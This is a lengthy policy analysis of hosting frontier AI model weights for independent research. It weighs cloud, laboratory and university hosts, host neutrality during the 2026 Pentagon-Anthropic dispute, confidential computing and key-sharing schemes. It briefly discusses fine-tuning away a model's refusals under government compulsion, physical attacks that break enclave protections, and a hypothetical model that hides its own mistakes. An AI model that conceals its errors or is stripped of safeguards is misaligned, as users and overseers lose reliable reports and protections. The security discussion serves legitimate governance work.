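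A university has the same problem and a smaller staff to handle it. If one of the two engineers in the earlier cost estimate left, the host might lose the only person who understood part of the system. Grants can also end. NDIF, for example, relies on National Science Foundation funding, and a campus that lost such a grant might have to shut down a working deposit even though no supplier had withdrawn.

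### Moving a deposit within a month

A host depends much less on a vendor it can leave quickly. One month is a reasonable target, because a longer gap in access could use up much of a visiting researcher's stay.

Moving the original weights to a new host is the easy part, even if the current host has a strict output cap. The developer could deliver a fresh copy to the new host and have the old copy destroyed, so the current host wouldn't have to send the weights out.

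The researchers' own modified models would be harder to move. An adapter with ten billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would take about a week to transfer under the 32-kilobyte-per-second cap from the SL5 example. A fully retrained model is as large as the original, so the host would have to get permission to carry it out on a drive or repeat the training at the new site. The host should therefore save the training data, code and settings separately, although repeating the training might produce a slightly different model.

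The new host also needs suitable chips. Anthropic (2026) offers Claude on the platforms of all three large cloud vendors, which suggests that one model can run in several places. But according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic told investors that its software for spreading work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and accelerators from NVIDIA and AMD took years of investment. That software serves a huge business, whereas a research host would need only one copy running on one kind of chip. Moving a model between two sets of NVIDIA servers should be fairly simple, but a version written for Trainium would be much harder to move to a laboratory. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI (2026) has agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The host should ask for a version that runs on chips it could rent or buy from several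 suppliers.

Contracts can also prevent a move. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon but took no legal action, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI can now offer its products on any cloud. But because a research deposit isn't an ordinary product, the agreement with the developer should name a second host in advance and permit a move there.

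No one has published a test of such a move, so the times below are rough estimates. A standby host is one that already has the developer's approval, a security authorization if it needs one, trained staff and a working copy of the software.

| Move | No preparation | Standby host ready | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster to rented cloud servers | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 2 weeks | Developer's approval |
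| FedRAMP High region to another vendor's | 2 to 6 months | 1 to 3 weeks | Security review |
| Open-science laboratory to another laboratory | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 4 weeks | Reserved computing time and different chips |
| Classified region to another vendor's | 6 months or more | 1 to 2 months | Authorization, cleared staff and modified models |
| Classified laboratory machine to another laboratory | 6 months or more | 1 to 3 months | Competition with weapons work |

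Only the unclassified hosts could plausibly move away from their vendors within a month, and only if they had prepared. DISA requires a vendor to give six months' notice before changing owners, which suggests that the government also expects moves to be slow. Without a standby, a host could become as dependent on its vendor as federal agencies were on GCC High.

The preparation need not cost much. The host would need to keep 16 B200s at both sites only during a move, which would add about $150,000 for a month at GovCloud prices. Rehearsing the move once a year with an open-weight model would reveal most of the technical problems without exposing the deposited weights.

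AWS recommends that agencies switch to another model on Bedrock if the first becomes unavailable. This works for an office that needs documents summarized, but a researcher studying how Claude represents false statements can't finish the study on Grok. A standby host wouldn't help if the developer withdrew permission, because that decision would apply to every copy of the model.

### The case for renting from a large vendor

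A host that leaves a large vendor has to take over the vendor's work, including security. Keeping one security specialist on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 of them. At $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 million a year. A large vendor spreads that expense across its customers and can often fix a flaw before they hear about it. The 2025 SharePoint attacks are some evidence in favor of renting, because they did not affect Microsoft's cloud version.

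The cost of an interruption may be smaller. If a vendor withdraws and the research stops for three months, the lost time is worth about $690,000, based on the earlier estimate of $2.76 million a year for a GovCloud deposit. A month of double rent brings the total to $840,000. With a one-in-ten chance of this each year, the expected loss is $84,000 a year, far less than the cost of the five specialists. A small host that worries mainly about interruptions should therefore rent from a large vendor and spend some of the savings on a standby.

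This calculation leaves out the chance that a vendor copies a rival's weights, which no standby could undo. But a developer that considered this a serious risk at Amazon would probably not sell its models through Bedrock.

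## Neutrality when a government controls the host

A cloud vendor would most likely stop hosting a model's weights over money or contract terms, but a government could also do so over politics. In 2026, the Defense Department ordered Anthropic's models off its systems after the two disagreed about how the military could use them. The US government owns or accredits most of the plausible hosts, so a similar dispute could stop unrelated safety research.

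A host is neutral if its decisions about access, experiments and publication don't depend on whose interests they serve. One test is to swap the names in a request. If the host would approve a study of OpenAI's model, it should approve the same study of Anthropic's.

The host should be neutral toward developers, governments, researchers and the public. It should treat competing developers alike and use their weights only for the agreed research. No government should get more from the deposit than the agreement allows. The host should admit researchers based on the quality of their proposals and a security check, regardless of their politics or employer. The public relies on findings it can't check, so the host should publish bad results as readily as good ones.

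No host is likely to be neutral toward all four. A host's likely bias depends mostly on who funds it and who can shut it down.

| Host | Whom it could favor | Why |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High region | Developers the vendor partly owns; the sponsoring agency | The vendor profits from their models, and the agency authorizes the system |
| Classified region | The federal customer and its suppliers | The customer decides who gets in and what comes out |
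| Classified laboratory machine | The NNSA and its suppliers | The NNSA pays for the machine and sets its mission |
| Open-science laboratory machine | The Energy Department and its industry partners | The department funds the laboratory, and companies give it computing credits |
| University center | Agencies that award grants; companies that give money or model access | The university needs both to keep its research going |

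### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Defense Department worked together without serious conflict until late 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military staff were already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms let them use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

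In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that surveillance law wasn't written for what AI can do with data about Americans.

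On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems.

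The department's main argument was about control. Hegseth said a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's justification, warned that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that news articles in the court record connect this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic's chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but a commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions. An early Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the designation but accepted that Claude raised some reliability concerns.

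Anthropic replied that it can't reach a model once it is running on a classified system. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the department then shifted its argument to changes the company might make before delivering each new version. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every developer. The department conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque, and the department tests each new version before using it.

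Anthropic also said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It had openly stated its restrictions and offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a saboteur would not normally do.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
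|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defense purchases | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's actions | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful, by 2 to 1 |
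| View of the free-speech claim | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The refused contract term was the reason, not the speech |

The two laws define the risk differently, so both rulings on the designations can stand. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter under the 2018 law, because the company shapes Claude's behavior every time it trains a new version and the military can't keep using an old version forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that also fits the models replacing it.

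Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deceptive acts and doesn't reach a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) also reports this argument. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

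The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. The refusal of the term was clearly a cause of the designation, which came only afterward. But Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. These statements make it hard to believe that Anthropic's speech played no part.

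*US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reconsidered its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and upheld it in June. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the full court acts, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

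### A Claude deposit during the dispute

Suppose that in 2025 Anthropic had deposited Claude in a Secret cloud region, with the Defense Department as the customer and cleared researchers studying the model. In early March 2026, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The study would have had to end by early September, and cautious officials might have stopped it immediately, as several civilian agencies did with their own use of Claude.

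The California court's March order would have offered little help, because it expressly allowed the department to move to other suppliers. The department could also have removed Claude without deleting every copy of the weights, and might have kept one as evidence for the lawsuits.

A deposit in a commercial part of a cloud would have been safer but still at some risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defense contractors, so Hegseth's announcement, read literally, barred them from doing any business with Anthropic. It could also have applied to universities with defense contracts. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated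 to the department.

But almost four weeks passed between Hegseth's announcement and the court's first order. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. A university's lawyers could easily have suspended a deposit of weights until the legal position was clear.

The dispute also reached the nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, which told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. It had earlier spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. A deposit of Claude's weights at Los Alamos would probably have stopped too, while research on OpenAI's o3 at the same laboratory could have continued. That difference fails the name-swapping test because neither the research nor the security of the two models would explain it.

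The appeals ruling creates another problem for developers. A developer that deposits encrypted weights and keeps the key can stop the host from running the model at any time. This is a sensible protection against misuse, but the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that someone might "deny" a product's function, even without a bad motive. On a Defense Department system, holding the key could therefore count against the developer. The law deals with government purchasing and might not apply to a research deposit, but a developer with other federal contracts has reason to be careful.

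### Whether a law could compel use of deposited weights

The government might also want to keep the weights and use them for something the developer had forbidden. Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see directly how the military used Claude. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A developer that deposited its weights on a closed government network would be in much the same position.

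The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them first. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Associated Press) reports that some experts considered his proposed use of the law unprecedented. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the government can use the law this way depends on what exactly it demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides.

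An order for an existing model without its usage restrictions would be easier to defend than an order to retrain the model, which looks like a demand for a new product. The act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. No court has decided whether a usage policy counts as one of those terms, because the administration apparently dropped the threat and used the supply chain designation instead.

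A research deposit would make compulsion easier in practice. In February 2026, the government needed Anthropic's cooperation to get a model without restrictions. A research host would have the weights, the serving software and the fine-tuning tools in one place. The government could order the host to remove the model's refusals, and the host's engineers might be able to train them away without the developer's help. If the government owned the laboratory machine, officials might act without a formal order.

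The developer could sue, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property the government must pay for if it takes them. But a payment years later wouldn't stop a military use the developer objected to.

Officials may also want a model switched off. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. If a similar order covered deposited copies, it could stop research on making that model safer.

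### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a little over three months after the ultimatum to Anthropic. It offers the government early access to powerful models through voluntary agreements. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out roughly this process:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
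2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. A participating developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order makes this access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It also says that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But under its final section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer would need a separate contract to make the protections binding.

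The order doesn't require developers to hand over weights, and an evaluator could test most cyber skills through an ordinary interface. Thirty days would also be too short for much interpretability research. The order is therefore weak evidence that developers would agree to a research deposit, although its list of protections could be a starting point for a contract.

The government also wants to use the models it assesses. On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, which assesses the models, also hacks foreign networks to collect intelligence, and a model good at finding software flaws would help it do that. The California court cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the Defense Department, its parent agency,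 was defending the claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that participating developers may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

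Smaller developers and outside researchers can't tell whether the government applies the same threshold to every company. A developer that has watched the dispute with Anthropic might also hesitate to decline a voluntary request from the Defense Department.

### The federal testing center's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has more experience testing unreleased models. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. The agreements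 also allow tests in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

These agreements show that five competing developers will give one government body access that they don't give the public. This is evidence that the developers trust that body, but weaker evidence that they would deposit model weights with it, because the announcement doesn't mention weights or tools for reading activations.

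The center isn't independent of the administration's priorities. It renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and its work includes assessing international competition in AI. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, toward protecting AI and other systems from attack. If a government host made the same shift, it could keep hosting deposited weights but give most of the computing time to cyber tests. A researcher studying whether models deceive users might get very little time, even if nobody formally refused the project.

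### FFRDCs as outside assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both helps set the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors, while government officials with clearances keep the final decision. The candidates it names include a MITRE center for national security engineering, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

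The federation gives two main reasons for using FFRDCs. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the agencies involved, so adding them to the process would take a manageable amount of time and money. Their agreements with the government also restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. This would avoid a weakness of FedRAMP, where the vendor pays the firm that checks its product.

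But the Defense Department pays the centers that the federation names. If one of them had found in March 2026 that Claude was more reliable than the models replacing it, it would normally have needed the department's permission to publish that finding, as defense FFRDCs do. The department was then telling two courts that Claude was a security risk. The proposal would therefore make assessors more independent of developers but not independent of the government. It would still improve on the present arrangement, since a separate team can catch technical errors that the NSA misses.

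The federation proposes FFRDCs as assessors, not as hosts for outside researchers. To hold a deposit, a center would also need its sponsor to accept the research as part of the center's official work, and the sponsor could later withdraw that approval.

### Whether laboratories and universities are more neutral

National laboratories are less independent than they look. Their scientists publish widely and work for a contractor, but the NNSA's response to the dispute over Claude shows how quickly a federal sponsor can stop a project. An open-science laboratory has no weapons mission and admits many foreign scientists, so it would probably treat researchers more evenly than Los Alamos would. But it still answers to the Energy Department, which would be subject to a presidential order to every federal agency.

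The government has less direct power over a university. No federal official can simply order a private university to stop a study that the government doesn't fund. But the government pays for a little over half of all research spending at US universities, and it can threaten to withhold that money. In April 2025, the Trump administration froze more than $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands on matters such as hiring and admissions. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard, but by then many of its researchers had gone months without their grants.

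Suppose a university receives $500 million a year in federal research money and spends $2.8 million a year on a deposit. If an official hinted that keeping the deposit endangered its federal funding, many administrators would close the deposit, because the funding at risk would be almost 180 times the deposit's budget.

Universities also depend on AI companies, which give them grants, fellowships and free use of models. The developer of the deposited model has the most influence, because it can withhold the next version if it dislikes a finding. A laboratory or cloud host would have the same problem, but a university has less to offer a developer. OpenAI gained a prominent government customer at Los Alamos, whereas a small campus host would mainly bring it criticism.

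A university is probably more neutral toward governments than any federal host, but not clearly more neutral toward developers. It has many sources of money and can sue the government, as Harvard did. Suing would be much harder for a contractor whose only major customer is the Energy Department.

### A foreign researcher and an embarrassing result

Suppose a Canadian scientist wants to test whether an American developer trained its model to favor the US government, for example by giving foreign agencies worse security advice. The classified hosts would turn the scientist away for lack of a clearance. An open-science laboratory might complete its checks on a Canadian in about three weeks, but it would have to use federal computing time for research that could embarrass the federal government. An agency sponsoring the deposit in a FedRAMP High region would have the same conflict of interest.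 A university would be the most likely to accept the project, if the developer agreed and export law allowed it.

Security clearance rules exist to stop spies, so excluding a Canadian wouldn't prove political bias. But if every host followed those rules, only people the US government had vetted could look for favoritism toward the US government. Foreign readers would have good reason to doubt a finding that there was none.

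A foreign government might want its own experts to examine the model. Conner says it is an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer that wanted a foreign government to examine its model too might have to leave the American program.

A finding could also embarrass one of the government's suppliers. Researchers at a classified host might discover, for example, that a model on GenAI.mil hides its own mistakes when it summarizes reports. Reviewers would have a legitimate reason to delay publication, since an enemy could exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it. The main executive order on classified information, from 2009, forbids officials to classify something merely to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the reviewers had acted for security or to protect the supplier.

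Selective publication could mislead the public even if every published finding were true. Suppose researchers find ten serious flaws in a favored supplier's model and ten in the model of a company that has fallen out with the government. If reviewers release only five of the findings about the supplier's model but all ten about the other company's, readers will think the supplier's model has half as many flaws.

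A university could also be lenient with a donor or developer. But a researcher there who published without permission would mainly risk a job or a lawsuit, while one who disclosed a classified finding could go to prison.

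## Dividing hosting and control among several parties

Hosting a model involves at least four jobs: providing the building, owning and maintaining the machines, holding the key that decrypts the weights, and deciding which researchers get access. A single organization could do all four, but then its biases and weak points would affect all of them. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that especially sensitive models could be available for research only when several parties approve, much as some safe-deposit boxes need more than one key to open.

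| Arrangement | Building | Machines | Decryption key | Who admits researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Host | Host | Developer | Host and developer |
| Vendor equipment at a laboratory | Laboratory | Cloud vendor | Developer, or several parties jointly | Independent panel |
| Hosts matched to risk | Several hosts | Several hosts | Varies by host | Each host, under shared rules |
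| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Dividing hosting and control makes theft and misuse harder, because one dishonest party can't do much alone. It also gives more parties the power to stop the research. If any one of four organizations could end the project by pulling out, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of losing the project that year would be about 19 percent.

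### Confidential computing with the developer's key

Weights that are encrypted in storage still have to be decrypted to run, which exposes them in the machine's memory. Confidential computing encrypts memory too, within a protected area called an enclave. The processor creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The host's software, including its operating system, can't read that key.

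The developer also needs to know what software is running in the enclave before it releases the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, uses attestation for this, much as AWS does with NitroTPM. A key service releases the decryption key only if the software's hash, signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for, matches that of the approved version. The enclave also sends a temporary public key, which the service uses to encrypt the decryption key so that only that enclave can decrypt it.

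A matching hash proves that the enclave is running the approved software, but that software could still have a flaw that leaks the weights. The developer and the host therefore both need to inspect the source code. They also need to check that the finished program came from that code, for example by each building it separately and comparing the results.

The key service can run in three places. The developer's account with the cloud vendor is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over that account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. A machine the developer owns avoids this problem, but the developer must then build a secure key service and connect it to the host. The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 measures as effectively requiring this third option. It would make remote shutdown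 harder, because the developer would no longer hold the only key on its own premises.

When the key service is outside the enclave, the host's main job is to keep the machines running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar division for companies that run someone else's closed model on their own premises. The operator doesn't get the unencrypted weights, but it can still cut the power or block the network.

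This arrangement makes a deposit more secure but no more neutral, because a developer that dislikes a study can refuse to release the key the next time the enclave starts. The enclave also doesn't stop an approved researcher from reconstructing weights from activations, so the host would still need to limit how much data researchers can take out.

Research also needs software features that ordinary use does not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude interpretability and fine-tuning from the scope of their design. Enclaves disable ordinary debugging tools, so the approved program would have to include a way to read and change activations. A service like NDIF, which accepts experiments as lists of permitted operations, would fit fairly well.

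### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilots

The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried this approach in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test on a rented Microsoft Azure machine with an NVIDIA H100. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals.

The institute supplied biology questions that it wanted to hide from Anthropic, and Anthropic supplied a model whose weights it wanted to hide from the institute. Each side first gave the other a fake version of its material to write code against. Both then reviewed and approved the code before the enclave ran it on the real material. Anthropic could therefore see the institute's evaluation code, and the institute's researcher could see the model's architecture.

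The trial used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five rows from a public collection of biology questions as stand-ins for a confidential model and dataset. It tested whether two organizations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but neither had a secret to protect.

Published accounts of the running time differ. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave. OpenMined reports that writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent most of the time writing and approving the computation. These figures are of little help in estimating the time for a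 frontier model.

The trial's organizers listed several obstacles to larger models. The parties would have to schedule work across many accelerators and agree on who pays for them. The timing of messages between accelerators might reveal something about the model. Researchers would also need to write experiments without seeing the full architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties had to be online at the same time, which would be inconvenient in a study with dozens of rounds of changes.

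Two pilots announced in August 2026 used real confidential weights and prompts. The nonprofit AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

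The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how one side can keep parts of its program secret as well, if a checker confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's serving software relied on too much proprietary code for this to work fully, so AVERI accepted some code that no one outside Google could inspect. Google also signed and verified the reports on what the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design was meant to require.

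The pilots are good evidence that an evaluator can hide its prompts from a developer, at least if the developer doesn't try to cheat. They are weaker evidence that a deposit would work, because Google owned the model, the cloud and the building, so Gemini's weights never had to be protected from an outside host. The evaluators tested the model with prompts, and the report doesn't describe anyone outside Google reading the model's activations.

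### Larger models and physical attacks

Encryption slows a single server only slightly if the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with encryption on and off, on a server with eight B200s. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering prompts and 10 to 13 percent when training. Poorly configured software lost 30 to 40 percent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they describe their method in detail and report the bad results too.

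A 3 percent loss on the GovCloud accelerators priced earlier would cost about $54,000 a year, much less than the cost of staff. Models that need more than one server are a bigger problem. In protected mode, accelerators can't exchange data directly with the network, so traffic between servers takes a slower route. Asad and Grunseid's largest model, with 397 billion parameters, fitted on one server, and their paper doesn't measure the delay between servers.

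The trillion-parameter model priced earlier would need two such servers. A host could avoid the problem by compressing the model to fit on one, if the researchers could accept the compressed version.

The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the server. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech attached a device to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that their attack, TEE.fail, also undermines NVIDIA's protection for accelerators, because an attacker can use the stolen keys to make an unprotected machine look protected. It also reports that Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop attacks requiring physical access.

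In a deposit, the people with physical access work for the host, the party the encryption is supposed to keep out. Guards, cameras and sealed racks would help against a single dishonest employee, but much less if the host itself wanted the weights, because it employs the guards. A developer worried that a government might keep its model shouldn't rely on confidential computing in a government building.

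Errors in the surrounding software can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws in a Meta service that uses enclaves to process private messages. The security firm found them before launch, and Meta fixed them. A research host would need a similar audit, repeated whenever the core software changed.

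### Vendor equipment at a laboratory

A cloud vendor can install its own racks in a customer's building and disconnect them from its public cloud. In the second arrangement, an open-science laboratory would provide the room, power and guards, and the vendor would supply and maintain the machines. The developer would encrypt the weights, and an independent panel would choose the researchers.

The laboratory would get a well-supported system without building one, and the developer would get a site whose guards don't work for the cloud vendor. An attacker would need to get past the laboratory's security to attack the hardware, and would need the vendor's access to tamper with the software. The laboratory and vendor could still collude, or one careless employee could let the other side's staff work unsupervised. A sensible rule would require a laboratory employee to be present whenever vendor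 technicians open a rack, and to understand the work, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not.

Companies already use parts of this arrangement. NVIDIA has published a reference design for running closed frontier models in data centers that customers control. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies protecting proprietary models on customers' premises. These customers want answers from a model, so the designs deny them access to its internals. Supercomputing centers are working on a similar split for medical data. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes plans at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing center, under which an outside institution would run all the software and the center would have no access to stored or transmitted data.

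The panel is the less tested part. It might have three outside scientists, one person from the laboratory and one from the developer. The developer could object to a project because it threatened security or trade secrets, but not because the result might be embarrassing. The panel would publish its reasons for each refusal and apply the name-swapping test to similar requests about different companies' models. If each of the five members spent eight hours a month on applications at $150 an hour, the panel would cost $72,000 a year.

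A panel has little power if the developer can overrule it by withholding the key. One solution is to divide the key among the developer, the panel and the laboratory so that any two can unlock the model. In the simplest form of the standard method, secret sharing, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single point reveals nothing about it.

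With this scheme, no party could run the model alone or block a study by withholding its share. If each party had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing in a given year, the chance of at least two refusing that year would be under 1 percent. The shares should come together only in the enclave, since anyone who saw the complete key could keep it.

Developers would probably resist this, because the panel and the laboratory could then run the model against the developer's wishes. A compromise would let the developer stop a project immediately in a security emergency, but require the panel's agreement to keep it stopped for more than, say, two weeks.

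The panel also couldn't protect the project from the government. The Energy Department could order the equipment switched off, and the laboratory would still have to review foreign scientists under its own rules. On a classified network, the panel could choose only among people with clearances. The arrangement would work better at an open-science laboratory, or at a university that could afford the physical security.

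### Matching hosts to risk

No single host needs to hold every model. Universities could hold older or smaller ones, more secure sites could hold current ones, and classified systems could handle tests that involve secret information. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) similarly keeps lower-risk models outside its most protected area.

Other proposals also match access to risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the benefits of open weights for its two lower tiers of models but not release the weights of the highest tier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that credentialed researchers could still download some models above a safety threshold. Each research group would then have its own copy, so this approach is a poor fit for a model whose theft would be dangerous. The paper also describes sandboxes, which are closer to a deposit because researchers work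 with a model without getting its raw weights.

A model's risk is better judged by what a thief would gain that isn't already available than by the model's age, since a two-year-old model might still be good at finding software flaws. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, stealing the closed one adds little danger, although the developer could still lose trade secrets. Universities could reasonably host such closed models. Researchers would learn how a particular company's models work, which they can't learn from another company's open weights.

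Three sample projects show how the division might work.

**How a model represents false statements.** The group in the earlier example wants to check whether the pattern it finds also exists in the newest model. It should start with an older model at a university, where students can take part and new code takes hours to install. It would then briefly test the finished method on the newest model in a FedRAMP High region. If both models have a trillion parameters, 12 weeks on a shared university cluster and four weeks in GovCloud would cost about $301,000 for hardware and security review, compared with about $688,000 for all 16 weeks in GovCloud. The main risk is that the method doesn't work on the newest model and the group needs many more weeks in GovCloud.

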